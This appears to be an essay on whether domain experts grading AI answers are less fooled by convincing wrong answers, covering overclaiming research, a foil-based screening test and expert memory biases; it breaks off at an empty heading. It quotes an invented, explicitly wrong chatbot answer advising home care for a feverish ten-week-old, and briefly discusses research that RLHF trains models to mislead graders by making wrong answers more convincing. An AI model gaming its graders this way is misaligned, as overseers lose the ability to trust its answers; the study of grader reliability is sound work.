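# Does domain expertise protect graders from convincing wrong AI answers, or change which ones fool them?

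## What graders do and how expertise could matter

A grader is a person who judges whether an AI answer is correct. Developers pay graders to score answers from language models, researchers treat graders' verdicts as the measure of a model's accuracy, and ordinary users act as graders when they decide whether to believe a chatbot. Graders make some of their mistakes because of features unrelated to correctness, such as an answer's length, fluency or technical vocabulary. The obvious remedy is to use graders who know the field, and how much this helps depends on how that knowledge changes the way they read an answer.

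Take an invented case. The parent of a ten-week-old baby tells a chatbot that the baby has a temperature of 38.6 °C but is feeding normally, and asks what to do. The chatbot gives this made-up and wrong answer:

> A temperature of 38.6 °C is a mild fever, and the usual cause is a self-limiting viral infection. Normal feeding is a reassuring sign of adequate hydration and perfusion. Dress your baby lightly, offer feeds often and check the temperature every four hours. See a doctor if the fever lasts longer than 48 hours or rises above 39.5 °C. A 2021 review of febrile infants in primary care supports this approach.

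The advice is dangerous because a baby under three months old with a fever above 38 °C needs emergency care. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), in which physicians graded chatbot replies, gives this rule as an example of information that no reply should leave out.

A layperson can check that the reply addresses the question and does not contradict itself. She has to trust the 48-hour and 39.5 °C limits, the word "perfusion" and the review. The reply never mentions the baby's age, and nothing in it shows her that anything is missing.

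A generalist, such as a hospital doctor who treats adults, knows what perfusion is, that most fevers are viral, and that the same advice would be sensible for a healthy older child. She rejects the answer if she remembers the rule for young infants. Otherwise, her training gives her reasons to accept it that the layperson lacks.

A paediatrician can judge the advice from the patient's age and temperature alone, but to check the citation she would have to read the review. If the advice had been sound, she might well not have done so. When ten domain experts tried out a question-answering system for scholarly papers in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one set out to check the citations. The others noticed wrong ones by accident, if at all.

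Real lay readers do better on cases like this than one might fear. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen chatbot replies about common health problems. For the wrong reply about a child with a high fever, 17% agreed that the advice was accurate and 71% disagreed. For a wrong reply about a headache with visual disturbance, 36% agreed. Judging a wrong answer to be correct is a false acceptance. The opposite mistake, false rejection, turned up as well: 30% disagreed with one of the correct replies about the feverish child. (The researchers decided themselves which replies were accurate, without a clinician, so these rates are rough.)

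"Perfusion" and the unread review in the invented answer are surface cues, features that affect a grader's verdict without bearing on whether the answer is correct. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how such cues influenced three academics who scored chatbot answers over three rounds. The scorers tended to treat the number of references as a sign of credibility, whatever the references were, and they valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. None of them objected when a chatbot correctly said that a certain UNESCO charter did not exist and then listed the changes the charter had made. The study shows that length and references can sway educated readers, but its sample was very small. The scorers were also researchers in communication technology reading about health services and bus refunds, so the study cannot show whether a transport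 lawyer would have been swayed too.

Because of that gap, the word "expert" needs a narrow meaning. Domain expertise is tested knowledge and skill in the field an answer belongs to, not a title or a person's opinion of herself. The adult physician knows a lot about medicine, but a ten-week-old baby puts her at the edge of her competence, inside her broad field but outside the part she works in. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne describes a related problem, in which people with real expertise in one field pass judgment in another where they lack it. He gives the chemist Linus Pauling as an example. A chemist who judges a distant subject has visibly left his field, but the adult physician is still within medicine, so she and whoever hired her may not notice that she is outside the part she works in.

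### Why people grade, and when false acceptance costs most

Much grading is used to evaluate AI models. For example, *DSArena* (2026) uses 2,038 human votes to rank models on data-science reports. Other projects collect verdicts on single statements and use them as the answer key for later tests. If graders miss an error, the key stays wrong, and a detector that finds the error will seem to have raised a false alarm. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people mark errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, then sent 834 doubtful passages to medical experts and fact-checkers. In about 70% of comparisons on those passages, the medical expert saw an error where the original grader had seen none. The reverse happened in under 3%.

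That imbalance arose partly because the researchers picked passages where some grader or an AI judge had suspected a mistake. It also doesn't measure the effect of expertise, because the first group already mixed medical professionals with students and AI researchers. The experts were an imperfect standard too, since two experts who read the same passage disagreed 19% of the time.

In everyday use, a false acceptance harms whoever acts on it. In training, it also changes the model. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human verdicts, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then adjust the main model until its answers score well. Suppose a grader accepts a share *h* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and a share *p* of the model's answers are correct. The model's approval rate is then

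*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers correct, which raises *p*, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises *f*. If graders approve 80% of correct answers (*h*) and 50% of wrong ones (*f*), and half of all answers are correct (*p*), the approval rate is 65%. Raising *p* to 60% increases it to 68%, while raising *f* to 60% increases it to 70% without making any more answers correct. False rejections also do harm because they withhold reward from good answers, but they don't reward the model for producing bad ones.

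The reward model can add distortions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models preferred jargon and vague statements more often than people did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that human graders' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious bugs in that experiment and doubt the size of the effect, though they accept that the incentive to mislead is real (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts).

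### Four things expertise might do

Expertise could improve a grader's discrimination, meaning how well she tells correct answers from wrong ones. It could move her acceptance threshold, which is how convincing an answer must seem before she accepts it. It could also change which cues mislead her, or have no effect. The made-up figures below illustrate each possibility for graders judging 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. In the two threshold rows, discrimination is the same as the layperson's.

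| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Which wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson, for comparison | 80 | 50 | – |
| Expert with better discrimination | 90 | 20 | mainly those that field knowledge does not expose |
| Expert with a stricter threshold | 63 | 31 | the most convincing of the layperson's 50 |
| Expert with a looser threshold | 91 | 69 | the layperson's 50 and 19 more |
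| Expert whom different cues mislead | 80 | 50 | many that the layperson rejects |
| Expert on whom knowledge has no effect | 80 | 50 | much the same 50 |

Most people who pay for experts expect better discrimination between right and wrong answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate, because they lack the structured knowledge this requires. That claim is too strong for simple cases. Between 62% and 87% of Denecke and Gabarron's lay readers endorsed each accurate reply, while 11% to 36% endorsed each inaccurate one, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. If expertise works by supplying missing facts, experts should have a large advantage when spotting an error requires such a fact, as with the feverish baby. Their advantage should be smaller when anyone could catch the error,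 or when the question is near the limit of their competence.

A shift in threshold is easy to mistake for skill. The stricter expert in the table lets through 19 fewer wrong answers than the layperson, but she also rejects 17 correct ones. Expertise could make a grader stricter or more lenient. A survey of AI research systems, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), cites work in which people who overestimated their own skill relied too little on AI. A specialist who recognises the vocabulary and silently fills the gaps in an argument might instead become more lenient. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) states that any test of whether people catch AI errors must also check whether they leave correct output alone.

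An experiment with explanations shows how hard the two effects are to separate. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. Only giving arguments both for and against improved both figures, to 68% and 47%. The researchers conclude that the one-sided argument persades people without informing them. Their results are more favourable to it than that, because acceptance rose much more for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the four-point rise for wrong answers means little with 25 people in each condition.

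Expertise might also swap one weakness for another. A layperson may be impressed by a word like "perfusion", while a physician is impressed by a pattern of reasoning she uses every day. Palod and colleagues found a hint of this. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem at once, accuracy was 80% when they saw only the model's answer and 64% when they also saw its raw reasoning. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, accuracy was 47% without the reasoning and 62% with it. These are self-ratings and small groups, so the pattern may not hold up. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same medical answers. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, Google's model, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more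 accurate. So readers with and without training were responding to different things, at least for some models. The ratings do not show whether the physicians were ever wrong.

Expertise could also plausibly have no effect. Graders may not need field knowledge to spot an error, the error may be too hard for anyone to find in the time allowed, or the expert may skim the answer. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between people's trust in the replies and their confidence in understanding health information. This is weak evidence that expertise has no effect, because confidence is not the same as tested knowledge.

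These effects can occur together. A paediatrician could catch the fever error that fools a layperson, mark every chatbot reply down a little out of general distrust, and still pass a false citation that a careful layperson with a search engine would have found. Her overall accuracy would then reflect better discrimination, a stricter threshold and a weakness of her own. The mix would also depend on the questions. If she graded answers about adult cardiology, her advantage in discrimination might disappear while her distrust remained.

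### Grading, deciding and preferring

The relevant studies use three different tasks, and reviews often pool their results. In grading, a person judges whether a finished answer is correct. In advised decision-making, a person reaches their own conclusion, such as a diagnosis, with an AI's suggestion at hand. In a preference task, a person picks the better of two answers. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues use grading tasks, which provide the most direct evidence here.

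Making a decision with a machine's advice is similar to grading, because the person must still accept or resist what the machine proposes. It also introduces automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of help that showed people model answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right, but produced no reliable gain on questions it got wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's judgment of a factual claim did worse than unaided raters when that judgment was wrong. This last result applies almost directly to any grader who works with an AI assistant.

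People's final decisions don't always show what they noticed, though. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts would find errors planted in its AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Judged by their revisions alone, the experts would have seemed hardly able to tell sound ratings from wrong ones.

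The choice of advice also limits what a study can show about expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians who were not specialists in the task gained considerably from annotated AI advice, more than specialists did. All of that advice was correct, so the study did not test who would resist bad advice.

Choosing which of two answers is better is the task furthest from grading, because both may be wrong and the grader still has to pick one. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), when a question had a definite solution and one answer was objectively correct, people chose that answer only 74% of the time. They made mistakes on topics such as discount rates, taxes and square roots. Some voters may not consider correctness at all. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 16% of users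 give no weight to judged accuracy, though the figure depends on a modelling assumption. Users also differ in how they like answers presented. Including a table helps an answer slightly on average, but 42% of users prefer the same answer without one.

Preference studies are useful for finding candidate surface cues because they can hold accuracy fixed and vary the layout, but they are much weaker evidence about whether experts are right. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of AI answers in their own fields. The dietitians' overall preferences matched an AI judge's 68% of the time, and the psychologists' matched 64% of the time. We can't tell from overall preferences whether the experts disagreed with the AI judge because they saw errors it missed,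 or because they wanted a warmer tone or a plan better fitted to the client.

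## Establishing who is an expert on the question being graded

The adult physician from the feverish-baby example has a medical degree and perhaps twenty years of practice, and she would probably say that she knows a lot about fever. This makes her look like a good grader and is easy to find out, but it doesn't show whether she remembers the rule for babies under three months. A short test on fever in infants would show that, but someone would have to write it first.

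A credential shows that a person once met a standard across a whole field. It is easy for employers to check but too broad to establish who can judge one question, and researchers often accept weak versions of it. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), a study of how people come to trust an intelligent system, counted anyone with at least a year of university coursework in entomology as experienced, which puts a student in the same group as a working entomologist. The researchers also asked their 116 participants to rate their own familiarity with entomology from 1 to 7, but acknowledged that novices might rate themselves too high and experts too low.

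Years of experience measure a grader's exposure to a field, which may not include the question being graded. A doctor who has spent twenty years in adult cardiology has seen very few feverish babies, and the length of her career doesn't show whether anyone told her when she was wrong. Knowledge does grow with experience, at least if age is a fair stand-in for it. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, found that tested financial knowledge rose slowly and steadily throughout adulthood, but people's ratings of their own financial literacy surged among young adults, levelled off, and rose again late in life.

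Self-rating is the easiest method and the least reliable. A systematic review, *Accuracy of physician self-assessment compared with observed measures of competence*, compared doctors' self-ratings with outside measures of their skill. Thirteen of the 20 comparisons showed little, no, or an inverse relationship.

A knowledge test comes closest to measuring what a grader needs, but a badly scored one hides the difference between not knowing and being wrong without realising it. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) analysed science quizzes from 34 countries in which people could answer "don't know". As people's knowledge increased, their "don't know" answers fell faster than their correct answers rose, so wrong answers were most common among people with intermediate knowledge. The participants were members of the public, not specialists, but the difference matters for graders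 too, because a grader who is confidently wrong will record a verdict instead of admitting she doesn't know and passing the item to a colleague.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

One way to catch false confidence is to test for overclaiming, which means claiming to know something that does not exist. The test places foils, which are invented but plausible terms, among real ones. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) describes a survey about the 2016 US election campaign in which 15% of participants said they remembered fake news stories that had really circulated, and 14% said they remembered fake stories that the researchers had made up. Without the made-up stories, the 15% would have looked like a fair estimate of how many people had seen the stories that circulated.

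The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues made this into a standard method in 2003. Their over-claiming questionnaire lists names and terms from general knowledge, about a fifth of them invented, and asks people how familiar each one is. The 2003 paper used it to measure how much people flatter themselves, and a 2004 paper by Paulhus and Harms used it to measure ability. One list can serve both purposes because the answers show how readily a person claims to know things and how well they tell real items from invented ones.

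Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, used foils to find out who overclaims. Studies 1a and 1b dealt with personal finance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of finance and then their knowledge of 15 specific terms. Twelve were real, such as "Roth IRA" and "home equity", and three were foils: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The higher people rated their general knowledge, the more they claimed to know the foils, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

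Study 2 extended this to other fields, including biology, philosophy and literature. People overclaimed mainly in the fields where they rated themselves highly. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that this link held after controlling for general confidence. Someone who feels expert in biology may therefore overclaim about "meta-toxins" but not about philosophy.

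Study 3 tested whether people were showing off. The researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms were invented, which gave anyone who wanted to look clever a reason to spot the fakes. Warned participants chose "never heard of it" more often and overclaimed less. But those who rated their own knowledge highly still claimed to know more of the invented terms than those who rated it lower, so most of them probably believed what they were saying.

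Study 4 tested whether feeling like an expert causes people to claim knowledge they don't have. The researchers randomly gave people an easy quiz on famous US cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz led people to rate their knowledge of geography more highly and then to claim more familiarity with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. All three groups recognised real places like Philadelphia. Because the quizzes were assigned at random, the groups should have known about the same amount of geography to begin with, so the feeling of expertise was enough to produce the extra claims.

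Fradera's headline is stronger than the experiments support. Across the five studies, 570 people reported how much they thought they knew, but the researchers did not recruit experts. The effects may also be smaller than reported. *Improving the Replicability of Psychological Science Through Pedagogy* describes 11 attempts to repeat findings from the same journal's 2015 volume, most of which produced smaller effects than the originals.

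### What real knowledge adds

Nine years later, the same researchers studied the effect of real knowledge in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024). They pooled 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. People with more real knowledge claimed to know fewer made-up terms, a protection the researchers call "modest". It was stronger among people who saw themselves as experts, who are also the most inclined to overclaim.

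Both papers can be right because a person's knowledge and her opinion of her knowledge have separate and opposite effects on how many foils she claims to know. The invented figures below give the percentage that four kinds of people might claim.

| | Low opinion of own knowledge | High opinion of own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Little real knowledge | 15% | 40% |
| Much real knowledge | 12% | 25% |

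In both rows, people with a higher opinion of themselves overclaim more, as the 2015 paper found, and in both columns, people who know more overclaim less, as the 2024 paper found. The interaction is that knowledge lowers the rate by 15 points among people who think highly of themselves but by only 3 among those who don't. Comparing professionals with the public can mislead, because a confident expert (25%) overclaims more than a modest novice (15%), even though experts overclaim less than novices with the same opinion of themselves.

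The 2024 paper also found that knowledgeable people judged terms more automatically, and that this was associated with less false familiarity. Less knowledgeable people deliberated more, and the researchers suspect that some of them convinced themselves that they recognised a foil.

University College Dublin's *Knowing too much* seems to contradict the idea that knowledge protects against error. It reports that people who knew more about a topic were almost twice as likely to remember related events that never happened. However, the researchers measured knowledge by how many real events people said they remembered. Someone who readily says "I remember that" would score high on both knowledge and false memories, so the result may partly reflect a habit of saying yes.

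Han and Dunning (2024) report a result that is harder to explain away. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, they quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and recorded how confident people were in each answer. According to the John Templeton Foundation's summary, experts were less overconfident on average, but only because they got more answers right. On the questions they got wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts. This may differ from the foil studies because the task is different. A foil such as "annualized credit" should bring nothing to an expert's mind, whereas a hard question in her own field brings up real knowledge, some of which may support the wrong answer. In either case, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to which of her verdicts need a second look.

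### How a little training and familiar company inflate claims

A first course in a subject is a likely place for people to overestimate their knowledge. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) measured students' overclaiming before and after introductory classes. According to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025), students claimed 56% more knowledge of made-up financial terms after a semester of finance, compared with 8% more among students in a class on another topic. The finance students were also more confident that they could answer questions about the made-up terms, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. Students in a psychology and law class showed the same pattern, and their overclaiming was still elevated two years later.

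Because students choose their courses, the researchers followed up with two experiments that randomly assigned what participants learned. Participants imagined working as consultants and received a short lesson on GPS or on a control topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of made-up GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the lesson didn't cover, even after the researchers controlled for their test scores.

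Atir and Dunning attribute this partly to self-image, since people who have learned the basics start to see themselves as experts. They also argue that a basic course gives people a rough mental framework into which an unknown term seems to fit. A student who has just learned about fixed-rate mortgages can guess what a "fixed-rate deduction" ought to be and mistake the guess for knowledge. This complicates the entomology study's rule, because a year of coursework may make people feel expert without making them so.

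Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2025), in *When do people claim to know the unknowable?*, found that people also claim more knowledge of made-up terms when the surrounding terms are familiar. Made-up terms such as "reversed index" appeared beside either well-known terms like "bond" and "debt" or less familiar ones like "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". Seeing terms they knew led people to infer that they knew the topic, and so must know the made-up term too. A chatbot answer that surrounds one fabricated term with ten ordinary ones might have the same effect on a grader, though the seven studies measured only claims of knowledge.

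### From claiming a term to accepting an answer

A person may claim to know "annualized credit" without accepting a wrong answer that recommends it, or the reverse. A grader may think she has seen the term before, read the sentence around it, and still reject the advice as nonsense. The layperson in the fever example may not know what perfusion is and accept the answer anyway because she trusts the chatbot. Overclaiming should do the most damage when a grader would otherwise have looked something up.

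Some evidence supports that last step. *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* (The Learning Scientists, 2026) describes research in which a little medical knowledge made people feel able to diagnose common diseases but made them worse at it. They felt no need to learn more about the patient's symptoms when offered the chance. But these people were making their own diagnoses rather than judging an answer they had been given.

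In *Who Falls for Fake News?* (2020), which comes closer to grading, Pennycook and Rand found that people who overclaimed knowledge also judged fake news to be more accurate. This links claiming to know foils with accepting false claims, but the participants were members of the public judging news, not specialists judging answers in their field. *Ask to Know More* (2022) also asked people to judge fake claims. Participants who were familiar with the claims judged them real in 416 of 480 cases (87%), while those who were unfamiliar with them judged them fake in 242 of 346 (70%). Familiarity with a false claim isn't overclaiming, though, since a person may truthfully have heard it before.

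Even a grader with a perfect foil score could be fooled. Cantor and Marsh (2017) found in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* that experts sometimes fail to notice when a question contradicts facts they know well.

No one appears to have published an experiment that tested the same specialists on both foils and wrong AI answers from their own field, though it would be inexpensive to run. If the specialists who claimed to know more foils also accepted more wrong answers, after allowing for how much they knew, foils would be a proven screening tool. Until someone does this, a high foil score is a good reason to test a candidate further, but not to reject her.

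### A screening test with foils

The following procedure takes about half an hour per candidate. It uses the findings on overclaiming where they apply and common sense elsewhere.

1. Start from the questions the person will grade, not from her profession. Pick 20 real terms on which good answers to those questions depend, from common to rare. For fever in infants, they might include "bulging fontanelle", "occult bacteraemia" and "procalcitonin". For each term, write a short question that only someone who understands it can answer.
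2. Write ten foils by recombining parts of real terms, such as "biphasic fontanelle sign" or "neonatal pyrexic reserve". Ask a specialist to confirm that none of them exists or closely resembles something real. Cashmere, Oregon is a slightly unfair foil because there is a real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington State, and someone who claims to know it may only have the wrong state.
3. Ask candidates to rate their own knowledge before they see any terms. Don't begin with easy warm-up questions, because an easy quiz can raise both self-ratings and overclaiming.
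4. Tell every candidate that some terms are invented, then show them all the same list in the same order. A foil is more tempting among familiar terms, so scores from different lists are not comparable.
5. Collect the familiarity ratings first, then ask the short questions about the real terms. Allow "don't know", and count it separately from wrong answers.
6. Supervise the test, and don't allow AI tools. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), a GPT model scored perfectly on an overclaiming questionnaire with foils such as "choraline", which sounds like chlorine.

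Suppose four people apply to grade answers about feverish babies, with these invented results.

| Candidate | Self-rating (1–7) | Real terms claimed (of 20) | Questions right (of 20) | Foils claimed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General paediatrician | 6 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| Physician for adults | 6 | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| Paediatric infection specialist | 7 | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Children's nurse | 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

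Self-rating alone would rank the paediatrician and the adult physician equally and put the nurse last. The test questions separate the two physicians, because the adult physician claims to know 18 real terms but can answer questions about only 11. She may still be an excellent grader of answers about adults. The nurse knows less than the paediatrician but seems to know the limits of her knowledge, which makes her useful if graders are allowed to decline questions.

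It is better to measure knowledge and overclaiming separately than to combine them into one score. Subtracting the share of foils claimed from the share of real terms claimed gives the adult physician 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and the specialist 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40, even though the specialist answered seven more questions correctly. Signal-detection formulas make this separation more exactly for verdicts on answers.

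Ten foils also give only a rough measure. Someone who claims six of ten could have a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so a difference of one or two foils between candidates isn't meaningful. A high score isn't a character flaw either. Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, found a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence but no link to risk-taking. People also tend to overclaim more on subjects important to their self-image, according to *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence*, and for most specialists their own field is surely one.

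The infection specialist is the difficult case because she knows a lot but also overclaims often. Rejecting her over a test that nobody has linked to grading would waste knowledge that few people have. The employer should first ask her to explain the six foils she claimed to know. If she describes a real sign with a similar name, the foil was probably a bad one. If she infers a meaning from the parts of the phrase, she is doing what the students did after their finance course, and a chatbot's fabricated term might fool her in the same way.

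A short grading trial would then test that. She could grade twenty answers about feverish babies. Ten would be wrong because they rely on an invented sign, test or drug. The other ten would be sound but contain rare real terms, to check whether she has merely become suspicious of anything unfamiliar. If she catches nearly all the fabrications and passes nearly all the sound answers, the employer can ignore her foil score. If she accepts several fabrications, another warning is unlikely to be enough, because people in the 2015 study who rated their knowledge higher still overclaimed more after being warned. Someone else, who need not be a doctor, should look up the key terms in each answer before it reaches her, so that she can spend her time judging whether the advice is right for the baby.

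## Predicting which wrong answers an expert will miss

The twenty-answer trial would show whether a specialist accepts invented signs, tests and drugs. To find out what else she might miss, an employer has to plant other kinds of error, and choosing them well requires some idea of how expertise affects reading. Psychologists have shown how knowledge affects attention and memory by comparing experts with novices, mostly on trick questions, word lists and chess problems. Hardly any of the participants judged an AI answer, so applying these results to grading usually requires an inference.

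### Errors that contradict what the expert knows

People often miss errors that contradict what they know, even though these are the errors that knowledge should most help a grader catch. If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the first experiments on this "Moses illusion", by Erickson and Mattson. They warned people that some questions might be distorted, but people still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. The figure fell to 26.5% when the wrong name came at the start of a statement that people had to mark true or false.

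Cantor and Marsh tested the illusion on biology and history graduate students, who answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. Each group was expert in one field and novice in the other. One question was about the US state where the forty-niners searched for oil, though they were searching for gold. The students fell for fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. They still fell for some, even when the researchers bolded and underlined the wrong word, so they probably hadn't skipped over it. According to The Conversation, even biology graduate students will try to answer a question about the "two atoms of helium" in water.

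*Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) attributes the illusion to how closely the wrong word is related to the right one. People often miss the error when a question puts Moses on the ark instead of Noah, another Old Testament figure, but they notice it when the question names Nixon. The false statements a paediatrician is most likely to miss should therefore be close to the truth, such as "three weeks" where the rule for feverish babies is "three months".

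Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people catch more distorted questions when such questions are common. Half the answers in the twenty-answer trial are wrong, so a grader who sees mostly sound answers in her daily work will probably catch a smaller share of errors there than in the trial.

### Gaps that the expert fills without noticing

An expert can also read something into a text that isn't there. Arkes and Freedman (1984), in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, compared 16 students who knew a lot about baseball with 16 who knew very little. The two groups averaged 37 and 3 correct answers on a 45-question quiz. Everyone read four short baseball stories and half an hour later rated whether each of a set of sentences had been in a story, from 1 (certain it had) to 7 (certain it hadn't).

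In one story, the fielding team attempted a double play (getting two players out at once), but a runner scored from third base. Anyone who knows the game can infer that the double play failed and the batter was safe, but this wasn't stated in the story. Experts were still more certain than novices that they had read the sentence "The batter was safe at first", with average ratings of 2.6 and 3.8, where lower means more certain. They were also more certain of having read it than novices were of a sentence that was actually in the story.

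In another story, a manager brought in a new pitcher to face a left-handed hitter. Managers normally choose a left-handed pitcher in this situation, and experts were better at rejecting a false sentence describing the pitcher as right-handed (4.7 against 3.4). The researchers had included this sentence by mistake, but the result may be their most useful one for choosing graders. The experts' knowledge made them worse at noticing that an expected statement was missing and better at noticing that an unexpected one had been added.

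A second experiment compared students in Ohio and Oregon on stories about Ohio. Again, the students with local knowledge falsely remembered what they could have inferred. They did better than the others when the false sentence had no special connection to the true one. In the baseball experiment, experts had also mixed up synonyms such as "sacrifice" and "bunt" more than novices did, but that difference wasn't statistically significant in the second experiment. Each experiment used only two stories to test inferences. Arkes had found a similar effect earlier when trainee speech and hearing therapists read a list of symptoms of Down's syndrome. Those who recognised the syndrome later "remembered" symptoms that weren't on the list.

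Word lists produce the same kind of error. In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) showed 40 students eleven animal names that are also names of American football teams, leaving out three others: eagles, panthers and cardinals. The 20 students who knew more about football recalled more of the names they had seen, but also more of the missing ones. The two groups did equally well on a similar list of body parts, so the difference wasn't one of general memory. Baird (2003) had found the same pattern for investment terms among people with investment knowledge.

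Pansky, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Positive and negative effects of gender expertise on episodic memory*, found a larger effect. They had 80 students study lists of items from categories in which either women or men could name more examples, such as cosmetics brands and beer manufacturers, and tested them a day later. In categories that their own sex knew better, students recognised 81% of the items they had studied, compared with 68% in the other sex's categories. They also wrongly recognised 70% of the tempting items they hadn't studied, compared with 51%.

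Researchers disagree about whether this is a real weakness. In a conference abstract, *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025) report repeating the test with team logos and fans of American football and ice hockey. Fans again made more false alarms in their own sport, but their memory was no weaker. They were more willing to say "I saw that" about every logo from their sport, apparently because they had seen all of them many times before the experiment. When tested with unfamiliar photographs of games, fans remembered those from their own sport better.

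A grader could make the same mistake by crediting an answer with something she knows from elsewhere. Suppose a reply tells the parent to go to hospital "if the baby has a fever" without saying what temperature counts as one. A paediatrician may assume this means 38 °C and mark the reply complete, but the parent would have to guess. Unlike the participants in these experiments, though, a grader usually still has the text in front of her. The risk should be greatest when she scores the completeness of a long answer from memory.

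### Familiar patterns and familiar solutions

Eva, Norman and colleagues concluded that experienced doctors read a case more holistically than students, who work through its details. They asked medical students, residents and internists to read case histories and make diagnoses, then tested what they remembered. The students consistently remembered more than the internists.

This reading style could make an expert miss the one detail that doesn't fit, such as the age of the feverish baby. But Eva and colleagues didn't show this. An internist who can't recall a detail ten minutes later may still have used it to reach the right diagnosis.

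There is stronger evidence that a familiar solution can stop experts from finding a better one. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) review experiments in which they asked chess players to find the quickest win in a position. The position contained a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. In a second version, they moved one bishop so that only the three-move checkmate worked. The table gives the percentage of players who found it.

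| Player | Standard deviations above the average player | Both checkmates possible | Only the shorter one possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

The familiar checkmate lowered Masters' performance to about the level of Class B players who had never seen it. The players didn't realise this was happening. A separate group of Candidate Masters said they were searching for a shorter win, but an eye tracker showed they kept looking at the squares needed for the familiar one.

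These figures don't mean that experts are more prone to fixation than novices, because the weaker players never saw the version with both checkmates, and among the stronger players, the best escaped the trap most often. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared 17 experts with 17 unrated club players. In a problem where the familiar move was good but another was better, eight players in each group chose the familiar move. In three other problems, where the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it and most club players avoided it too. The equal result comes from a single problem and may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that expertise protects people more against bad familiar ideas than against adequate ones.

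This suggests that expert graders are likely to miss wrong answers that apply the field's standard method to a case where it works tolerably but is still the wrong choice. They will probably reject answers where the standard method plainly fails. Grading differs from the chess task in one important way, because the chess players thought of the familiar solution themselves, whereas the AI gives one to the grader. Asking graders to work out their own solution first wouldn't necessarily help, because they could become fixed on it and reject a correct answer that uses an unfamiliar method.

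### The field's usual format and sources

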